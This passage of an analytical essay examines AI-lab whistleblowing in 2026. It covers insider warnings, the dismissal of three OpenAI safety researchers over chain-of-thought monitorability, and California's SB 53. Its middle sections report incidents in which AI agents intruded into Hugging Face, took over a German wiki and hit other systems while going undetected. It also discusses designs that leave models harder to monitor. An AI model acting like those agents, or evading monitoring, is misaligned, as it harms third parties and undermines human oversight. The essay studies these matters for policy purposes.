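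Krietzberg's remark appears in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a column by a reporter who wanted Coxon to provide emails, screenshots, or examples of leaders ignoring a warning sign (Forlini, 2026). Forlini thought that without them Coxon was more likely to cause anxiety than change. This is a fair complaint about what the public could check, but Forlini was also partly asking Coxon to hand over the kind of material that confidentiality agreements cover.

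Her prediction held up less well. Two days after the column appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and said his company would accept *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing access to its staff and systems. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports. American lawmakers who rarely discuss AI also responded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

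Coxon can't take all the credit. Six members of the House had proposed compulsory security audits in July, before his warning, and he thought the OpenAI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face that month had made an agreement to slow down more likely. His warning was general, but the public had just read about a specific incident that seemed to support it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also helped by publicly agreeing with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making AI safe once it is much smarter than people. His admission about the plan deserves weight because it concerns his own employer, but the 10% is his personal estimate, which nobody can check against a record.

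People who offer no documents depend on listeners trusting their judgement and sincerity. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, which made him easier to believe, but he kept his equity in OpenAI. According to AFP's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he called the OpenAI equity "blood money" in November and said he liked money, then promised a few days later to give its full value to AI safety organisations. His finances would not matter much if he had produced a memo, as Williams did.

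Coxon added few particulars when he testified before the New York City Council in October. He said that the companies had a "startup mindset" of moving fast and fixing things later, and that nobody yet knew how to control any AI system. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Coxon would have received no money under that bill for his warning, because he had not reported a violation.

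### Benton, Engels and Robinson

Joe Benton published his statement on 11 September, about two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team. He shared Coxon's fears, but his complaint was more about secrecy. He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving and how close they were to AI that improves itself. He also wanted stricter requirements to report incidents and near misses.

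Benton told readers that outsiders can't see what happens inside AI companies, which many of them already suspected. He did not reveal any incident that Anthropic had hidden. In Scheppele's terms, he was complaining about a shallow secret, and to remedy this he proposed a rule to make companies answer the questions outsiders already have.

Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team around the same time. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *'We need more time'* (2026), he described a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years. He wanted more time for aligning models, or making them reliably do what people intend, and for "actually knowing how aligned current systems are".

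That last wish points to knowledge that neither kind of disclosure can supply. If researchers don't know how well aligned a model is, publishing the company's files won't reveal it. An insider can still disclose that the company doesn't know, which may be more alarming than a secret. But the remedy is research, and Benton and Engels both later joined METR, which tries to measure such things from outside the company.

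David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned the same week OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that people needed to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. Thezvi agrees, saying that people determined to get around a rule will always manage it.

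Published standards don't make every AI safety failure reportable as a specific breach, because a company can run every test it promised and still ignore what the results suggest. But a bad safety culture presumably leads to bad decisions, and an insider who describes two or three of them gives outsiders something to check.

### How long the 2026 incidents stayed hidden

The AI incidents of 2026 do not fit the argument from unregulated risk well, because they had already affected identifiable outsiders. Forlini notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack did things that would have been crimes if a person had done them. It is less clear whether the law holds a company responsible for something none of its staff intended. But an insider who knew of such an incident could have named a date, a target and the company whose agents were involved. It is still disputed how long the companies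 knew before the public did.

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and newspapers had reported the company's role by 22 July.

Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) object in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced it. That is true, but if OpenAI's dates are right, it didn't yet know on 16 July that it had anything to disclose. Its failure was that it didn't notice for a week. The secrecy charge is stronger for what came next. NPR reports that later investigations, which came out on 26 August, found the attack larger and more severe than the first reports had suggested. That was more than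 five weeks after OpenAI identified its agents, though some of that time surely went on finding out what had happened.

The German-language wiki is a clearer case of concealment, though the evidence comes from unnamed people. OpenAI's agents began using the site in late May. Outside researchers found the activity in late August and published their findings on 4 September. Reuters' *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected* cites two people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

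OpenAI replied that it had not been able to read the researchers' report, that it had disclosed relevant incidents, and that the wiki did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face incident because it was unrelated. That last reason explains why the wiki was missing from one report, but not why OpenAI said nothing about it anywhere else. Four people told Reuters that some investigators had wanted to look more widely but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

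Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reports that the researchers worked from what anyone could read on the site. Without inside help, they could show what the agents had done, but not that OpenAI already knew. Reuters' sources disclosed that, which exposed the secrecy about the event. Neither disclosure would have been nearly as informative alone.

Koch and his co-authors cite a *New York Times* report of 23 September for the Australian Medicare site incident but do not say when OpenAI learned of it, so readers can't tell from their account how long the company kept it quiet. Rai describes two more incidents, also without saying when the company learned of them. The table lists the date of each event separately from the date the company learned of it, because only the time after the second date can count as secrecy.

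| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Who made it public, and when | Time from knowledge to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July, by its own account | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July; OpenAI's role was public by 22 July | At most about two days; over five weeks for the full reports |
| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | From late May | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | Outside researchers, 4 September | Weeks |
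| Australian Medicare site (OpenAI) | No date in Koch's account | No date in Koch's account | *New York Times* report, 23 September | Unknown |
| RubyGems, a software repository (OpenAI) | May | No date in Rai's account | Outside researchers, 11 September | Unknown |
| A third party's system (Anthropic) | January | No date in Rai's account | Anthropic, 9 September | Unknown |

One well-supported delay does not prove a standing practice of concealment, and a company that takes eight months to discover an incident has a different fault from one that knows about it and doesn't report it. But there are other signs of a practice at OpenAI. Koch and his co-authors quote a complaint that it was "refusing to tell" members of Congress who had asked about other incidents. By then the secret was shallow, since the legislators knew enough to ask, but they still didn't get answers. Altman said of the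 delays that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked."

An insider who told a reporter about the wiki in August would have disclosed one event. With a list of every such event that OpenAI had decided not to announce, the insider could have shown that the silence was a policy. Such a list would have been very similar to the engineer's fact (b).

### What a company may reasonably keep back

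Some of this secrecy may make people safer, and Aschenbrenner's memo gives one reason. If an advanced model is dangerous in the hands of the company that built it, it is probably more dangerous in the hands of a thief, who has no safety team and has made no commitments. An insider who publishes a design to prove that it is unsafe could help someone else build it.

Incident reports can also help attackers. A full account of how a model got out of its test environment shows attackers weaknesses that other companies may share. Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the software's maker privately and publish only after there has been time to fix it. The same practice makes sense for a newly discovered ability of an AI model, because it gives defenders time to prepare before the ability becomes public.

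A safety researcher should also be able to write that a test is worthless without worrying about how the sentence will look in court. If staff expect every draft to reach a newspaper, they may stop writing such things down, leaving later investigators with a tidier and less honest record. Brown and Williamson went as far as having lawyers manage its research.

These are good reasons to withhold designs, unrepaired weaknesses and internal arguments, but much weaker reasons to withhold the fact that an incident took place. A company can announce that its agents entered someone else's system on a certain date, and that it has told the owner, without revealing how the model works or what the safety team said about it. Sometimes it should wait until the owner has repaired the damage, because naming the target earlier would invite others to attack it, but the delay should have an end date. In the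 case of the wiki, the agents' messages were already on a public website, so OpenAI's silence seems to have protected only OpenAI.

The engineer's fact (c), the design change that makes a model harder to monitor, seemed harder to disclose safely. But Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI acknowledged in its published documentation that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor. OpenAI evidently thought it could admit the effect without helping competitors too much. The engineer's company would need to explain why it can't do the same.

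## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang spent their last months at OpenAI arguing against designs that would make its models harder to monitor. The company dismissed all three on 1 October 2026. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers say was a pretext.

### The dispute before the dismissals

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in late 2024. Such a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and people can read this text, called the *chain of thought*, for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before either joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to preserve this ability. A company could lose it by building models that reason more internally and write less down. Wang was a co-author of the paper, as were leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind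 and Meta.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies were discussing efforts to build such models. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a senior executive and a board member, and shared it with Greenblatt after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to speak with him about it.

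Greenblatt's second connection to OpenAI was through METR, which hired him as a contractor to help read the logs when OpenAI let it investigate the Hugging Face attack. The investigators worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for them, complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak and Greenblatt talked on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

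All three stated their views openly. thezvi collects posts in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### From the Astra article to the dismissals

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he also worried publicly about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began an inquiry into the leak.

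Security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others. OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside researcher about its model designs, and Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October. Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in the article. The three say they have never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

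In its first statement, OpenAI said that three people, whom it did not name, had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Critics called them whistleblowers the same day, as the headline of Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) shows. The critics could not yet have known what the three had supposedly shared. The word also fits awkwardly with the researchers' defence that they gave away no secrets.

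### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and three of its safety and advisory bodies (listed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and to keep letting its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

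Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the researchers' defence of their conduct. They wrote that they had communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" and had acted "within the working norms of the time". The second claim is weaker than saying that they followed every rule, because people can follow a workplace's norms and still break a policy that their colleagues routinely ignore.

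OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces their statement, which refers to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" without specifying the breach. The leaders also said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, would stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and was about to sign contracts with outside assessors. In an internal memo that it gave to reporters, OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. The company also told NPR, whose report appears as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment.

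The three researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Each gives a different account of what the company told them in person.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but the use of Signal was not the sole reason |
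| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any | The same comment about Signal |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

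Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. Both were in a position to notice hostility to their work, but neither has produced a message or a witness showing that it led to the dismissals.

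### Congress and the weeks after

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their letter contained eleven sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. The Democrats asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

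These are good questions, because a specific answer would let outsiders start to test the company's account. The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. That request is harder to grant as worded, because a model's design can be safety information, and few companies would promise to keep an employee who had given it to a competitor.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar. In a follow-up to that reply, Casar had already said that the company's "unwillingness" to give Congress the information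 it requested was deeply concerning. Whoever gave them, the warnings are a much clearer example of reporting a specific danger than anything publicly known about Balesni, Korbak or Wang, because the employees identified a defect before it did any harm and told people who could have fixed it.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut off METR. It instead signed agreements with METR and three other outside organisations on 16 November. But all three objected that the access fell well short of what Altman had promised in September, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Balesni said that in his last week he saw auditors haggling over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's promise.

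California sued OpenAI the same day over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The lawsuit does not concern the dismissals, but it could bring out internal records that the three researchers could not have published themselves.

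### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that the three raised safety concerns and that OpenAI knew about the concerns. Nobody disputes that Korbak talked to Greenblatt on Signal or that Wang could open an executive's inbox. The two sides disagree about whether the three broke clear rules on information and whether that was why OpenAI dismissed them.

The public does not know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, what the further breach of trust was, or what the deleted messages contained. It also does not know who The Information's sources were, or whether any of them worked at OpenAI.

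OpenAI and the researchers could both be telling the truth about what happened and still disagree about whether it deserved dismissal. The researchers deny *sharing confidential* information with outsiders, while OpenAI, in its statements, accuses them of *mishandling sensitive* information. An employee who discusses permitted material over an unapproved app may have mishandled it without revealing a secret. Unnamed people made the more serious allegation to the Wall Street Journal that the three had shared confidential information with a safety organisation, but OpenAI's research leaders did not repeat it in their statement of 9 October.

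### One conversation, two descriptions

Roger Boisjoly's worry about cold rubber was fairly easy to separate from his employer's commercial secrets. A worry about monitorability is much harder to separate because the danger lies in the model's design, which is what the company most wants to hide. An employee can hardly ask an outside expert whether a planned design is dangerous without coming close to describing it. The employer can then call the conversation mishandling of information, while the employee can call the same messages raising a concern.

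OpenAI's managers may sincerely believe that they were only enforcing information policy. If so, they are not lying, but the policy could still be unreasonable. If a policy bars staff from getting any outside advice about a danger, enforcing it suppresses the concern, whatever the managers intended.

Still, evidence could show which of the two explanations is more likely. If OpenAI would also have dismissed a researcher who used disappearing messages to discuss equally sensitive work with a friend at a chip supplier, the policy explains the dismissals well. If other staff messaged outsiders on Signal and kept their jobs, the three researchers' opinions become a more likely explanation. Security staff also questioned other people, so OpenAI presumably has some of this evidence.

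Wang's case is the weakest fit for the idea of a single act with two descriptions. Reading an executive's email is not a way of raising a safety concern, and someone who did it deliberately would be in trouble at almost any company. Wang says she opened the email by accident. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

### What protection would have required them to show

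To claim protection for reporting a particular wrong, the three researchers would have had to identify an act or a danger and show that OpenAI dismissed them because they reported it. Their best candidate is the danger from designs that are harder to monitor. They raised it inside the company, and Balesni says he took it to a board member. Under definitions of whistleblowing that include internal reports, they could have made a disclosure without telling an outsider anything.

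In his proposal, Balesni recommended a rule for the whole industry and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking one. To report a danger at OpenAI, he would have needed evidence that a particular design there seriously increased the risk, and most of that evidence would have been confidential. Korbak's complaint that METR had too little access was more specific, but he could not yet have accused the company of breaking its promise of broader access for evaluators. Altman did not make that promise until 12 September, after METR had published its report.

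To be protected for disclosing institutional secrecy, the researchers would have had to show that OpenAI was withholding information that outsiders needed to judge it. They might have managed this for designs the company had not announced. It would have been harder for Astra, because the article of 1 September had already made it a shallow secret at most, meaning that outsiders knew at least that something was being withheld, and OpenAI itself had admitted the effect.

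A more basic problem is that an insider who claims this protection has to say they revealed something, so it would not help Balesni, Korbak and Wang, who say they didn't. It might have helped The Information's source, if that person was an insider.

The three needed protection for people whom an employer wrongly suspects of a disclosure. A rule could forbid retaliation against anyone the employer *believes* has made a protected disclosure, whether or not they have. Even then, they would need to know what OpenAI believed, which they could have learned from a written statement of reasons. Without one, Korbak can deny leaking in general but cannot answer a charge about a particular message.

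### Whether talking to an evaluator is disclosure

OpenAI appointed Korbak to talk to METR. If he told METR's investigators what the company had agreed to share, he was doing his job without dissenting or breaching confidence, so it would be odd to call this whistleblowing or leaking.

Permission to talk to an evaluator normally covers only certain people and subjects, and it may also cover only certain means of communication. For example, OpenAI could allow Korbak to discuss the attack logs with Greenblatt, and Balesni to discuss a proposal about future models with him, without allowing either of them to describe Astra's design. An employee could then send Greenblatt one message as part of assigned work and commit a serious breach with another that same afternoon. Nobody has publicly shown that any message was such a breach.

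Korbak defends disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They do protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they also leave a company no way to check what its staff told an outsider, and the staff no way to prove their innocence. Someone who handles a company's contact with its auditors should probably keep a record, if only to protect himself.

Because managers can read messages on the company's Slack, an insider is unlikely to use it to tell an evaluator that the company has left something out, for example by suggesting that the evaluator ask for the logs from a particular month. That suggestion would reveal no designs or files, but the evaluator would learn from it that there is something to ask for.

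Talking to an authorised evaluator therefore becomes disclosure when the insider reveals something the company chose to withhold. Whether that is justified depends on what the company withheld and why. But if staff may pass on only what managers have approved, the evaluator is unlikely to learn about problems the managers would prefer to omit. Nothing public shows that Korbak hinted to METR at anything OpenAI had withheld, and he says he raised his objections about access internally.

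### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI had good reason to guard the information it was worried about. Even Anthropic, which has been more open to outsiders than most companies, told staff not to share model architectures when it gave METR "employee-like access", because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI also faced a real threat. The Free Press Journal reports that police had arrested a man only weeks earlier for allegedly bugging the company's meetings.

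Keeping designs secret can also serve the cause the three researchers cared about. If Pachocki was right to worry about a race, a safety researcher who tried to stop a less monitorable design by leaking it might have helped it spread.

The company had also tolerated a good deal of dissent. It employed Balesni while he said publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and it made Korbak, a known critic, its technical contact for the most embarrassing investigation in its history. Managers who wanted to silence critics would have been unlikely to give one of them that job. (They might have come to regret it, of course, once METR's report came out.)

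Finally, OpenAI may have evidence that it can't properly publish. Describing the breach could reveal the secret the company was protecting, expose it to a lawsuit, or damage the three researchers' careers more than a vague statement does. If the investigators found that all three had knowingly broken important rules several times, dismissing them would have been reasonable even though they were right about monitorability.

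All of this depends on facts that OpenAI has not shown anyone outside the company. Its respect for privacy explains why it did not make them public, but does little to explain why it did not give them to the researchers in writing, especially after Balesni invited it to. Thezvi suggests that OpenAI may have learned from the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose account of the reasons it gave him made it look worse. After that, a lawyer might well advise the company to say less.

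That advice has a downside for the staff who remain. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but such fear is to be expected, because employees who can't tell whether the offence was the app, the recipient or the opinion have reason to be careful about all three.

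## Legal protection that depends on a violation or a danger

Korbak's former colleagues would have less to fear if they knew in advance which conversations the law protects. American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason that no law forbids. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that no general federal statute stops private employers from punishing whistleblowers. Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as railway and food-processing workers. Judges in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, but employees find it hard to predict what a judge will count as such a policy.

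An employee who sues under a whistleblower statute must show that they belong to the group it covers, reported something within its subject matter, had good enough grounds for believing it, and told a recipient the statute recognises. They must also connect the report to the penalty, which is hard because managers rarely write down that they are retaliating. Under many statutes, the employee therefore only has to show that the report contributed to the decision, and the employer must prove that it would have done the same anyway. If the employee succeeds on every point, the court considers remedies such as reinstatement or lost pay. An employee who fails on any point usually loses, so a researcher with perfect evidence of a crime can lose because they took it to a reporter.

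Most whistleblower statutes protect reports of a violation of law. Some also protect reports of a danger, even if no one broke a law. Legislators have been much more reluctant to protect someone merely for revealing that an institution keeps secrets.

### California's two tests

Most developers of frontier models are headquartered in California, so its law matters most. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that their employer is breaking a federal, state or local law and reports it to a government agency or to someone in the company with the authority to deal with it. But it does not protect an employee who reports a danger to the public that breaks no law.

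California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, partly fills this gap. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year have extra duties. Under SB 53, a *covered employee* may report that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

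SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks, and that courts may have to decide. Other employees are still protected when they report violations. Contractors have neither kind of protection unless a court treats them as employees, and neither do the companies and nonprofits that evaluate models for developers. METR's investigators were insiders at OpenAI in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 would not have stopped OpenAI from punishing METR for going to the authorities.

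The definition of *catastrophic risk* narrows the test further by requiring a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

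As LawAI points out, an employee who expects a model to kill 49 people can't use this test. An employee who expects criminals to use a model for a huge cyberattack can't use the test either, because a human would be directing the attack. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions chatbots that encourage users' delusions. A chatbot could harm thousands of people this way without harming more than one in a single incident.

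The threshold depends much more on the size of the harm than on its probability. Someone who is certain that a model will kill forty people does not meet it, but someone who sees a small, real chance that it will kill a thousand may meet it. Legislators presumably wanted to keep ordinary product complaints out of a law about catastrophes. That makes sense when deciding what companies must publish, but it is a strange reason to let a company fire someone for warning about forty deaths.

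Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include newspapers or outside safety groups. If Balesni, Korbak and Wang had given confidential information to an outside safety organisation, as the unnamed people cited by Common Dreams alleged, SB 53 would not have protected that disclosure, however dangerous the designs were.

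Korbak's warnings inside OpenAI are a more promising basis for protection. As a safety researcher he was plausibly a covered employee, and SB 53 protects reports to a superior as well as reports to the attorney general. If California law governed his contract, he would need to show that he had reasonable cause to see the kind of danger the law covers, and that his warnings were a "contributing factor" in his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It could still win, but it would have to show a court the evidence of mishandled information that it has so far withheld.

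It is less clear what Korbak would get if he won. SB 53 lets courts award lawyers' fees and order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues. Judges considering such an order must take into account the "chilling effect on other covered employees". But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts lawsuits over what relief is available. LawAI believes employees could claim damages under the existing Labor Code, and SB 53 does leave other remedies in place. Damages would matter far more to a company than the state's penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation.

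### Specific, substantial and reasonable

The phrase "specific and substantial danger" adapts wording from federal law, which since 1978 has protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A Senate committee said at the time that this would protect, for example, a nuclear regulator's engineer who alleged that a reactor had an inadequate cooling system, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency was not properly protecting the environment.

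In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that a danger is more specific if the harm is likely and may come soon, and more substantial if the harm would be severe. A California court need not read SB 53 the same way. If it did, AI employees would probably find it much easier to show that a danger is substantial than that it is specific, because few people doubt that a model outside human control could do enormous harm, but hardly anyone can say when that might happen.

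Coxon's warning about the whole industry resembles the complaint about the environment, while Aschenbrenner's memo about a particular security weakness is closer to the engineer's report on the cooling system. The kind of detail that makes a wrong easy to check therefore also helps an employee meet the test, even though the employee need not allege a wrong. Bullock and Arnold expect that the pending federal bill, which uses the older wording, would not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms."

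Protection also depends on how the law words the requirement about belief. A *good faith* standard requires that the employee sincerely believed what they reported, while *reasonable cause* also requires decent grounds. Neither requires the report to be correct. If our engineer searches the records and finds no sign of a promised test, the report can be protected even if a colleague had run the test under another name. These standards are more lenient than De George's and Davis's accounts, in which the duty to disclose depends on the danger or the wrong being real.

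SB 53 uses both standards. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal process for covered employees who believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI notes that an employee could use the process as intended, lose their anonymity, and have no retaliation claim under SB 53 because their belief was honest but not reasonable enough.

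Companies worry that looser wording would invite weak claims. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had access to the bill's protections, many more might use them unfairly. He also wanted to protect trade secrets and spare companies from being "dragged in public". In the extreme case LawAI describes, a law protects every disclosure about frontier models, so a company can obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's employees.

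Limiting who may receive reports deals with most of this. When someone makes a weak report to the attorney general in confidence, rivals learn nothing from it and the company's reputation doesn't suffer. So it seems the law can define dangers broadly as long as it strictly limits who may hear of them.

Employers have a better argument that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could first report some vague danger, then accuse the company of retaliation. The company would have to meet the demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence, and might settle even if it had done nothing wrong. This is a good reason to require a reasonable belief, not just a sincere one. It doesn't justify a threshold of fifty casualties, since an employee can invent a large danger as easily as a small one.

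### The September amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which compared successive versions. Legislators narrowed this to the present definition between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes. The Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the change "concerning".

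It is unclear who asked for this form of protection. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said through his communications director that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in discussions. Wiener himself said he could not recall many of the details. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic as supporting the amended bill and several business groups as opposing it or demanding further changes, but warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

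Some criticism of the final text goes too far. Any employee can report a violation before it hurts anyone, and a covered employee who reports a danger needs only reasonable cause. Yet the San Francisco Public Press reported that employees have protection only if a safety problem has already injured or killed someone, or if they foresee a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another former supporter, said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause. She is right about the likely effect on a nervous employee, who must still decide whether a danger meets every part of a long definition without knowing how a court will read it.

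Some changes since the earliest drafts have helped employees. One version that LawAI examined set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries instead of 50, and the only company misconduct it listed was making false or misleading statements about critical risks. The final law imposes many more duties on companies, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation. The amendments most hurt contractors, and employees outside safety work who see a danger that breaks no law.

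### When silence becomes a violation

A *transparency duty* is a legal duty to publish or report specified information. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

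Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of these duties.

These rules help employees who know about concealment. Before SB 53, an employee who reported that a company had skipped a promised safety test might have struggled to name a law it had broken. A large developer that skips such a test now breaks California law, and any of its employees can report the breach without showing that it endangered anybody. LawAI says that employees can for the first time correct a company's statements about its safety framework, but only by telling the authorities.

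A transparency duty thus makes some institutional secrecy a specific violation. The employee no longer has to persuade anyone that outsiders deserve to know, because the legislature has already decided that they do. The employee only has to show what the company was required to disclose and that it failed to do so.

The legal duties apply only within their definitions, so they do not make every danger or false statement a violation. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a company misdescribes its tests of a model capable of devastating cyberattacks. The damage runs to tens of millions of dollars and comes from people misusing the model, so the risk may not be "catastrophic" under SB 53. If it isn't, the false statement isn't about catastrophic risk either, and an employee would have to show that the company misled people about compliance with its framework or broke some other law.

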